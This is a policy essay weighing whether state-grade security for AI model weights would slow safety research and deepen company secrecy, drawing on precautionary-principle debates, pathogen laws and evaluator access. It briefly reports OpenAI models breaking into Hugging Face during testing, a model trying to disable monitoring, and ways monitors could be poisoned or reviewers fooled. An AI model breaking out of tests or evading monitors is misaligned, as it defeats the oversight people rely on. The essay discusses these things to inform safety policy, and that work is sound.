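Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedes condition with a gamble that offers equal chances of winning 10, winning 5, losing 5 and losing 10. If the chance of winning 10 falls from 25 to 15 per cent and the chance of winning 5 rises to 35, the gamble becomes worse. If the chance of losing 10 also falls to 15 per cent and the chance of losing 5 rises to 35, it is as good as before. The condition requires that such a balance always be possible, even when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Precaution rules out these trade-offs once the difference in danger is large enough, which is roughly the source of the contradiction. Peterson thinks the other three conditions are reasonable, so he rejects precaution.

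Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but disputes its assumptions. The proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think the principle matters most when nobody can draw up such a list. Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants, for example, came as a surprise. This objection partly applies to model weights, since the route from theft to a biological attack is fairly well understood, but nobody can list everything a thief might do with a future model.

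He also objects that the Archimedes condition simply denies that some outcomes are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits. Believers in precaution think some are, so it is no surprise that their principle contradicts the condition.

Finally, he argues that Peterson's version of precaution is flawed because it compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. His example is a leaking nuclear plant with two possible repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair kills the team in a single scenario with a 10 per cent chance, and the other kills them in five different scenarios, each with a chance of about 6 per cent. Peterson's condition could favour the second repair because 6 is less than 10, although that repair is about three times as likely to kill the team. Any sensible reader of the precautionary principle would choose the first. A developer could make the same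 mistake with model weights, which can be stolen by many routes. If it compared two defences only by the most likely route, it might choose the one that left more routes open.

The objection about trade-offs seems to me the most important, but it is hard to defend, because anyone who relies on it has to accept that no benefit, however large, justifies a large enough increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. In Boyer-Kassem's example the fatal outcome is the death of ten workers, and a society that refused all such trades would build very few bridges. Refusing is easier to defend if "fatal" means the end of humanity, as in Taleb and colleagues' argument from ruin. Most biological attacks that a stolen model might assist would fall well short of that.

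Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer each objection and that the principle is "(still) incoherent" as a decision rule. In a rejoinder the same year, Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections. He claims to show only that Peterson's proof fails, not that the principle is coherent. The exchange matters less for model weights than its titles suggest. Sunstein's argument is unaffected if Boyer-Kassem is right, because it depends on the side effects of precautions and not on Peterson's proof. Even if Peterson is right, he accepts that the principle can be used in argument, or as a rule about who bears the burden of proof when people decide what to believe.

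### How much the objection defeats

Ahteensuu (2007) separates the claim that the precautionary principle is itself flawed from the claim that people should not use it for a particular decision. Sunstein and Peterson make the first claim, and Sunstein's argument succeeds against the unrestricted strong principle. The strong argument for state-grade security depends on the premise that, where nobody can rule out serious harm, people must protect against it until they prove safety. But nobody can rule out that SL5 would delay a discovery needed to keep AI under control, so the same premise would require a developer to prove SL5 safe before building it.

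Defenders of precaution reply that this is a caricature. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002), which Martin Peterson co-wrote four years before his theorems, argues that the principle need not force anyone to attend to absurdly unlikely dangers. Its example is a food colouring with a one in 10¹⁹ chance of causing cancer over a lifetime. Even if everyone alive ate it, the chance of a single case would be about one in a billion. Supporters can ignore such risks by requiring a certain strength of evidence before the principle applies, or by setting a probability below which a risk does not count, known as a *de minimis* rule. Applying that rule takes only a judgement about which side of the line a risk falls on, not an exact probability.

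Requiring a threshold of evidence answers the objection that any action might cause a catastrophe for all anyone knows. It helps less when there are plausible dangers on both sides. Theft of weights by a state would pass any reasonable evidence test, and so might the claim that an air gap slows the people who study a model. If both pass, someone still has to compare them. Sandin and colleagues also deny that precaution leads to more risk-taking, except where people frame the decision too narrowly, and they point out that narrow framing spoils other decision rules as well. That is a fair defence of the principle against its rivals, but in making it they concede Sunstein's practical point that a decision about security has to account for side effects.

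Sunstein's objection does not refute the weak principle. He suggests applying that principle by matching the response to the strength of the evidence: further research where the evidence is weak, disclosure of the risk where it is stronger, and regulatory controls where it is stronger still. A government could follow this advice on model weights without accepting any claim that his objection refutes.

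The objection also doesn't show that any particular side effect is large. Wiener says he lists his examples to show how common countervailing risks are, without vouching for each one, and he warns that some people exaggerate such risks. For instance, cleaning up a waste site adds to workers' risk only to the extent that it is more dangerous than the jobs they would otherwise have. Wiener is almost sure that three decades of American risk regulation did more good than harm overall. Whipple criticizes safety regulation in *Redistributing Risk*, but says that nobody knows how common such shifts of risk are, and that many if not most safety measures work without conspicuous ones. Sunstein acknowledges that precautions can also have unexpected benefits. Security built to prevent the theft of a biologically capable model would also make it harder for a state to steal the model for cyberattacks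 or to sabotage its training.

The same argument applies to opponents of state-grade security. An opponent might say that developers should stay at SL3 because nobody can rule out that SL5 would start a race between states. This applies the strong precautionary principle to security, and it fails for the same reason, since staying at SL3 might let a state steal the weights. Sunstein makes a related point about the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wanted to replace precaution with trust in society's resilience. Sunstein thinks this merely favours inaction, and that whether a society can absorb a shock depends on the facts.

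Psychological biases also work against security. A developer notices the delays and cost of security every day but doesn't see the thefts it prevents. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, and people on a flood plain are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Sunstein also notes that European farmers have used the language of precaution to keep out American competitors. An AI company that wants to avoid an expensive rule has a similar reason to talk about countervailing risks, so its warnings need evidence as much as warnings about stolen models do.

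## Would state-grade security slow safety research?

State-grade security would probably slow safety research, though unevenly. Under SL5, research that needs the weights of a company's strongest models would slow a great deal, while work on weaker models could continue much as before. SL4 should slow research less, because it can leave a model connected to its users. No company has built an SL5 facility, so nobody has measured the effect. The evidence comes from the draft design, the judgement of people who know the AI companies, and a study of how security laws affected research on dangerous pathogens.

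Safety researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, and how to stop it when it doesn't. If a developer guards its weights so tightly that this work falls behind, it may lower the risk of a biological attack but raise the risk of an accident with its own AI. That would be a clear case of the countervailing risks Sunstein describes.

### How each control affects the work

Much safety research is trial and error on the strongest model available. No theory reliably predicts how a model will behave after a new kind of training, so researchers train it, test it, notice something odd and try again.

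Interpretability and fine-tuning research both need the weights themselves. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so researchers have to read, and sometimes change, the model's internal numbers while it runs. Fine-tuning is further training, which alters the weights. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues moves both kinds of research into the weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code runs. It also bans interactive coding tools there, which let a researcher run a line of code, look at the result and decide what to run next. Researchers would have to write each analysis in full outside the enclave, wait for approval, run it, and start again for the next question.

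Waiting for approval slows short rounds of work more than long ones. If a round takes *r* hours and approval adds *d* hours, a researcher who does one thing at a time takes (*r* + *d*)/*r* times as long to finish each round. With a hypothetical eight-hour wait, a half-hour look inside a model takes 17 times as long, while a 40-hour training run takes only 1.2 times as long. Researchers could recover some of the lost time by preparing several programs at once, but the delay would clearly slow quick, exploratory work the most, and that includes much of interpretability.

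The limit on outgoing data also affects interpretability research. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 internal numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. That makes two megabytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the text itself. Recording these numbers for a million tokens would produce two terabytes of data, which would take 23 days to leave the enclave at one megabyte per second, the same time as the weights in the earlier example. Researchers would therefore have to analyse the data inside the enclave and send out only the results.

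Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by keeping a model's "thinking tokens", the reasoning it writes before answering, inside the enclave. This is awkward for safety research, because one way to catch a misbehaving model is to read that reasoning. Any monitor that reads it would also have to run inside the enclave, under the same rules on code.

Data from outside stays in a separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people review whatever the screening flags. The screening looks for poisoned training data and jailbreaks. Safety researchers collect jailbreaks to test whether a model resists them, so their test sets would probably be flagged more often than ordinary data. The draft lets each company set its own thresholds, and a sensible company would give these researchers a quick route through review.

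Staff would be another bottleneck. Someone with the highest clearance must help approve every operation on the weights and escort colleagues who lack that clearance. If a company has few such people, researchers will have to wait for them. New recruits also have to wait for vetting, and once vetted, they can discuss their results with fewer colleagues.

Researchers outside the company would lose the most, because the air gap would keep them from querying a model that runs only on the SL5 network. Their access is already limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and often share a single connection with a cap on use. Some evaluators want to test models earlier, during training, which SL5 would seal off. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants independent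 evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. An SL5 company could still admit evaluators in person, but it would have to vet or escort each one.

### What could carry on

Staff elsewhere in the SL5 network can still send questions to a model inside an enclave through an internal interface, and text is small enough to pass the bandwidth limit. Even at ten kilobytes per second, more than 200 million tokens could leave an enclave each day, though safety researchers would have to share that capacity with everyone else in the company.

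| Safety work | What it needs | Under SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the strongest models | Weights and internal activity | Moves into an enclave and loses interactive coding |
| Fine-tuning the strongest models for safety | Changes to the weights | Moves into an enclave and needs approvals |
| AI control, which tests whether monitors and restrictions would contain a model that tried to do harm | Many runs, and the model's reasoning | Continues partly through the interface, with some monitors inside the enclave |
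| Tests of behaviour | Questions and answers | Continues for staff; outsiders need special admission |
| Methods developed on smaller or open-weight models | Weights of those models | Continues, inside and outside the company |

The draft keeps lower-risk models out of the enclaves and allows rapid prototyping in the rest of the network. Anyone outside the company can also study the internals of an open-weight model without permission. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. That estimate weakens the case for guarding weights, but it also suggests that guarding them would hinder research less, since researchers shut out of the enclaves could still study models that are nearly as capable.

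Open models are an imperfect substitute for a company's own models in safety research. Some failures may appear only in the strongest models, and a technique that works on an open model has to be tested on the company's own before anyone relies on it. Studying an open model also can't reveal a fault that a company's training introduced into its own model. A good arrangement would be to develop methods outside the secure enclave and reserve time inside it for final checks, but an unexpected result in those checks would send researchers back to slow exploration inside the enclave.

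### What people close to the companies expect

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, gave a personal account of what the company would need to get right. He described ASL-4, the level above ASL-3 in Anthropic's policy at the time, as roughly the most the company could implement "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts". For the first models able to replace human workers in every remote job, he expected a version of ASL-4 that would stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A reply to *The Checklist* equates that with roughly SL4. On that reading, Bowman thinks a company could live with SL4 but would find SL5 a serious burden.

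The commenter agrees that SL5 would be "a large tax to operate under", especially if a company introduced it in a hurry, but still wants it. The commenter argues that once AI makes AI research more than five times as productive, the models will be so attractive to steal that developers must be able to withstand the best-resourced state attackers. The two mainly disagree about when SL5 becomes worth the burden.

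Bowman and the commenter also disagree about how much slowing interpretability research would harm safety. Bowman writes that Anthropic expects interpretability to become a "near-uniquely valuable source of evidence about safety". The commenter gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. If the commenter is right, the research that SL5 would hinder most is also research that developers can delay with relatively little harm. Control research, which the commenter rates more highly, depends less on access to the model's internals.

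Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who thinks both companies' protection is inadequate, told the Financial Times that better protection would involve isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, steps that could slow model development and improvement, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). A Taiwanese account, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, also reports that she mentioned a real economic cost. Because Rosen wants more security, she has no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks, though a company's employee might.

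These are all judgements, and none includes an estimate of how many months a project would lose. Bowman and Rosen were also speaking about research or model development in general, so their remarks support the claim that SL5 would slow a company down but are weak evidence that it would slow safety research in particular.

### What happened to research on dangerous pathogens

American biology offers a measured precedent. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. Congress responded with two laws on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from possessing them, including people convicted of serious crimes. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 made laboratories register, secure the agents, accept inspections and submit the fingerprints of staff who needed access.

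Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared scientific publishing before and after the laws. They studied the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both on the list, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on it, as a control. For each organism, they divided the number of research papers by US funding. The last column below is derived from their figures.

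| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated organism also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole rise. Dividing by that organism's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

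Even these figures probably overstate the laws' effect. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) noted that Dias and colleagues could not match grants to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, adds that they did not allow for the type of research or for the price of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Morse was not a neutral critic, since he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee behind its first rules, but the objections are sound. The biodefence budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases also rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. Much of a sudden increase like that goes on buildings, equipment and training, which yield no papers for years. *Klebsiella* research had no such increase, so comparing it with the others doesn't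 remove the distortion.

Some of the predicted harm did not happen. The number of papers published each year rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions had become gatekeepers. However, author turnover increased and international collaboration on anthrax declined. In interviews, researchers described working with others as slower and more tedious, and nearly all complained about paperwork. Morse also cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 per cent of select-agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators still thought the agents should be regulated.

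The comparison with model weights is useful mainly for predicting the direction of security's effect on research. Security made regulated research more cumbersome, and may have made it much more expensive, yet the field grew because the government paid for more of it. An AI company could likewise spend more on safety research to make up for lost efficiency. But more money cannot easily make up for lost time, and a company that expects to build far more powerful models within a few years may have little time to spare. Papers per dollar measures expense, not delay, and is a poor guide to the quality of the research.

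The pathogen laws were also much milder than SL5. Registered scientists could still work on ordinary computers and correspond with colleagues elsewhere. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval, whereas an SL5 enclave would hold one company's model in one building. On the other hand, much safety research on models is already done by sending them questions, which is impossible with a virus. So it would be a mistake to apply the figure of two to five times to AI.

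### Would research on capabilities slow just as much?

Security would also slow capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful, and a supporter of SL5 can argue that only the relative slowdown matters. Suppose security makes safety research *a* times slower and capabilities research *b* times slower. By the time the company builds a model of some dangerous level of ability, it will have done *b*/*a* times as much safety research as it would have without the security. If both slow equally, the amount is unchanged. If safety research becomes three times slower and capabilities research two times slower, the company will have done a third less safety research. If those figures are reversed, it will have done 50% more.

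Slowing a company's safety and capabilities research equally would help in some respects. People who study open-weight models or prepare for epidemics would not be under the company's restrictions, and they would have more time before the dangerous model arrived, unless other companies reached the same point first.

State-grade security could slow capabilities research too. The bandwidth limit may rule out training one model across several sites, and the huge amounts of outside data that developers want would all have to pass through staging. But safety research relies more on letting many people probe the strongest model in unplanned ways, and it gets more help from outsiders. The draft may put safety research at a further disadvantage, because the main use of its rules for free experimentation outside the enclaves is automated AI research. Developers could quickly try new training methods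 on small models, while the study of the finished model's inner workings stayed in the slow zone. Safety researchers could also do small-scale work under these rules, but they couldn't examine the model that worries them.

Priorities inside the company could matter as much as the design. A company under commercial pressure may put product work first when deciding whose code the reviewers test and whose experiments get a custodian's time. It could easily promise safety research a fixed share of enclave time, which would remove part of the problem. Without such a rule, safety research would probably slow somewhat more than capabilities research, although there are no conclusive data.

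### Security as a protection for safety work

A theft could also waste safety research, since a thief can strip out the safeguards that researchers built, and a developer that loses its lead loses time it might have spent on safety. How much delay this justifies depends on how likely the theft is. In the invented example used earlier, SL5 cut the chance of theft from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. If a theft would make all the developer's safety work worthless, that work has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its value without SL5 and a 98 per cent chance with it. SL5 therefore raises the expected value of the work if it reduces the amount done by less than about 18 per cent. If SL5 instead cut the chance of theft from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, the developer could lose more than half of its safety work and still benefit.

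The assumption favours security, because after a theft the developer still knows how to make its own copy safer, and other companies can still learn from the research. But the calculation also leaves out sabotage. An attacker could plant a hidden flaw in the data used to train a monitor without ever stealing the weights, and the monitor might then miss the behaviour it is meant to catch. The staging area that annoys safety researchers would also help protect their results from such tampering.

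SL5 would also contribute directly to safety. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They say that defences against states largely overlap with defences against such a model, although their first version includes none specific to it. The danger is no longer hypothetical, since Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face by themselves during safety testing. Laboratories that test such models need strong containment whether or not a foreign state is interested in the weights, so some of the delay that opponents blame on security against theft would happen anyway.

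### Building early and using AI labour

Some of the disruption comes from adopting security late. TIME's *Exclusive Report* quotes Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, who warns that companies could end up with dozens of data-centre sites that they "can't" refit to the required level of security. Similarly, a company that waits for an emergency would have to move its researchers into enclaves before anyone had written the software they need. A company that started now could build a library of approved programs for common kinds of interpretability, with settings that researchers could change without a new signature, and let safety teams practise with it while they still had ordinary access.

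Work done in advance has limits, since nobody can approve an analysis that no one has thought of yet. Tools made inside one company also have fewer users than popular public ones, so their flaws may take longer to surface, and having more engineers write code means more people could plant a flaw on purpose. Reserving the strictest rules for the few models that need them would help. The American government made a similar change with pathogens. Its 2005 rules applied the same controls to every agent, and scientists complained that this hindered legitimate work on the less dangerous ones. In 2010 the president ordered a separate top tier, for which a panel chose 13 agents.

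AI agents might remove more of the delay. They could write tests for a researcher's code, check it for flaws and prepare many experiments overnight, which would shorten the wait for a signature. Under the draft, protected models would design experiments and could send out brief plans for weaker models to carry out. If agents did most of the exploring inside an enclave, the ban on interactive coding by people would matter less.

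That requires trusting the agents, and safety research exists partly because nobody yet knows how far to trust them. Bowman expected developers not to let models freely modify their infrastructure and code, so engineers' time would remain scarce. The commenter thought companies would find that restriction unacceptable and should prepare to use AI safely in such roles. An attacker could also write code designed to fool an AI reviewer, a risk the SL5 draft mentions. A weaker, better-understood model might reasonably check routine code. But if the protected model reviewed the experiments meant to expose its own faults, the researchers would still have to check its reviews, and the experiments would again have to wait until they had time.

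## Would state-grade security deepen secrecy?

State-grade security would probably make AI companies more secretive, because the staff rules and government help that protect a model's weights also tend to restrict what people may say about the model. Protecting the weights does not itself require this secrecy, since a company can stop people from copying them and still publish what the model can do, how it has misbehaved and how the company controls it.

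This second kind of secrecy is a countervailing risk. If health agencies do not know that a model can help design a pathogen, they will not prepare for that threat. If other developers do not hear that a model broke out of a test, they may repeat the mistake that let it out.

### How protecting a file leads to protecting facts

Companies' case for secrecy is strongest for details of their defences, because attackers gain from knowing which controls are weak. This is a fair reason for the redactions in Anthropic's August account of its controls, even though they keep outsiders from checking those controls.

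SL5's rules for staff, which include monitoring and lasting obligations, are meant to protect the weights. But an engineer who handles weights also learns which tests the model failed and which warnings managers ignored, and anyone bound by a broad promise of confidentiality is likely to keep quiet about all of it.

Government involvement makes secrecy harder to undo. SL5 buildings follow a directive written for classified material, and the state might have to vet the people who work in them. An agency that warns a company about a planned theft, or lends it specialists, brings its own rules on classified information. The company can still publish its own test results, but it cannot declassify the agency's. Officials also have a reason to withhold documents, because they will be blamed for releasing one that helps a thief but rarely for withholding a harmless one.

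Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats protecting weights and protecting ideas as a single programme in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essays on the race to build AI that matches human experts. He wants air-gapped data centres with military-grade physical security, which would protect weights. The same list includes secure rooms for researchers, strict silos between teams, limits on employees' freedom to leave, and the threat of prison for leaks. He argues that ideas need protection years before weights do, because companies are working out the key techniques now.

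### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

RAND has studied the two problems separately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five-level scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months, so stealing such insights could save years of work.

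Insights also leak more easily than weights, for instance through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. The SL5 limit on outgoing data could delay the theft of weights for years, but a page of text describing a new training method would get through in less than a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which insights could leak. The experts they consulted rated methods that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, giving each person only part of the information. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated, shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than weight security does, and think a company might need the state's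 help with some of them.

It also shows that a company doesn't have to adopt both kinds of protection. A company that thought attackers were mainly after the weights could aim for SL4 on weights and only the second level on insights. Protecting insights requires secure weights, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods behind it, but securing weights mostly doesn't require a ban on talking about methods.

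The biological argument supports this narrower arrangement. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs a finished model, because a training technique is of little use without chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some insights might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, and a company could reasonably withhold those. But most of the case for keeping methods secret comes from competition between companies and between states, so fear of biological weapons cannot justify that secrecy.

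### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI adopted both kinds of protection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a July Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened controls on information and vetted staff more. According to the report, OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company protected its weights by keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

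OpenAI also had a policy called "information tenting", which let employees learn about a project only if they had clearance for it. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, cleared staff could discuss the project in shared office space only with others who had clearance. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with, because a person had access to either everything or nothing, and that OpenAI later refined them. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the policy slowed collaboration.

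All these accounts depend on the same newspaper report, and none claims that a tent hid a safety problem. The tents were also a weak response to DeepSeek, since they do nothing to stop distillation. But they show that a company may restrict conversation long before it has state-grade security for its weights.

### Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, secrecy created a safety risk at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. Too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, and water makes this easier because it slows the neutrons. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. According to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a popular retelling, they were wheeling around glass containers of uranium solution.

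Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, sent the young physicist Richard Feynman to deal with the problem. In his account, quoted by the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013), the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, named technically able people at Oak Ridge who had to attend the meeting and understand how to make the plant safe. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge did as he asked. In the retelling, officials first told him not to explain the danger, then gave way when he said this.

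Feynman told the story years later and enjoyed telling stories, so he may have embellished the dialogue. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he went to Oak Ridge and helped its engineers calculate how to store material without causing an accidental chain reaction.

To protect the bomb, the army had withheld information the workers needed to stay alive. The engineers had to learn how uranium behaves in storage to fix this, but they did not need the design of the bomb. An AI company could make the same mistake if one team knew that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, but compartments kept that from another team, which then gave the model new permissions. Requiring that warnings about a model go to everyone who works with it would prevent this without putting the weights at risk.

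### Secret patents

Evidence on how secrecy hinders invention comes from the American patent system. From 1940 to 1945 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders for inventions that might help the enemy. Each order halted the examination of a patent application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) studies about 11,200 of these orders, which were concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials.

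The office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so an invention from 1940 had been secret for up to about five years and one from 1945 for only months. Researchers can therefore compare long secrecy with short. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), later patents cited the 1945 secret patents 15 per cent more often than the 1940 ones. Taken alone, that gap could partly reflect differences between the two years' inventions, and citations are only a rough measure of influence.

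*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023), the published version of the study, found that secrecy restricted commercial use and impeded later inventions that built on the hidden ones. Companies that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Yet the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

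So compulsory secrecy worked, but it did harm that lasted until 15 years after the war. The comparison with AI is loose, partly because a company that files fewer patents in a field may still be inventing there and keeping the results secret. AI developers also already keep most of their training methods secret, so a government order would change less for them than it did for inventors who had meant to publish. An order might affect safety research more, because companies publish it more freely. If the order covered that research, researchers who care about publishing might move to other subjects, as the patenting companies did.

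### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued in 2025 that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He expects a company that builds such a system to use it internally for months before the public learns how capable it is.

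He thinks this is unsafe because only a small group would be able to notice if the system had aims its developers did not intend. Most of the world's experts on the problem would be outside the company. The insiders would be under pressure to believe their project was going well and would have few people to contradict them.

A little arithmetic shows how much numbers could matter. Suppose each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is

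P(missed) = (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is about 67 per cent with 20 reviewers and under 2 per cent with 200. Real reviewers are not independent, and colleagues who share a training method and an employer are likely to share blind spots. This strengthens the case for bringing in outsiders rather than hiring more insiders.

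Kokotajlo's ethical objection is that the heads of a secret project could direct an extraordinarily capable system while the public, and perhaps most of the government, did not know it existed and had no say in its use.

None of this is an argument against guarding weights. Publishing them would give a dangerous system to everyone, and the public could not hold a thief to account either. A company can guard the weights and still publish the information outsiders need, although some kinds are easier to release than others.

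| Information | Risk of publishing it | Cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Thieves learn which model is worth stealing | Governments and health agencies do not know what to prepare for |
| Incidents | Attackers may learn of a flaw the company has not yet fixed | Other developers repeat the mistake |
| Safety methods | Some details help people evade a monitor or classifier | Other companies' models stay less safe |
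| Training methods | Rivals catch up faster | Outsiders cannot judge how quickly the danger is growing |
| Details of the defences | Attackers can plan around them | Nobody outside can check the company's claims |

A company could publish most of what is in the first three rows, holding back a few details or waiting until it has fixed a flaw. The last two rows are harder to publish, but a company can let trusted outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

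### The evaluators' test

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding them inside AI companies with the right to publish their main findings, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access matters because outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

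Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has state-grade security, so their handling of the pledges shows how secretive companies are before they adopt it. Within weeks of the pledges, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

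Anthropic then gave way on much of this. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had admitted a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Staff from Apollo Research, another evaluator, started a narrower pilot at OpenAI in November. The terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

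| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

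The rules on talking to staff differ more. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

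OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. I agree, since an employee can ask a colleague a question without clearing it first.

In October OpenAI fired three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a rule on confidential information can discourage conversations about safety that it was not meant to stop.

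The most informative result so far comes from METR's separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. One of these was that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

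METR could reach that conclusion because it had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private one put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, which would not have helped anyone steal a model.

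Anthropic gave different reasons for its redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that the details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second reason has some merit, since a company that fears runaway AI development should not help its rivals speed up. But both reasons concern ideas, and they would apply however secure Anthropic's weights were.

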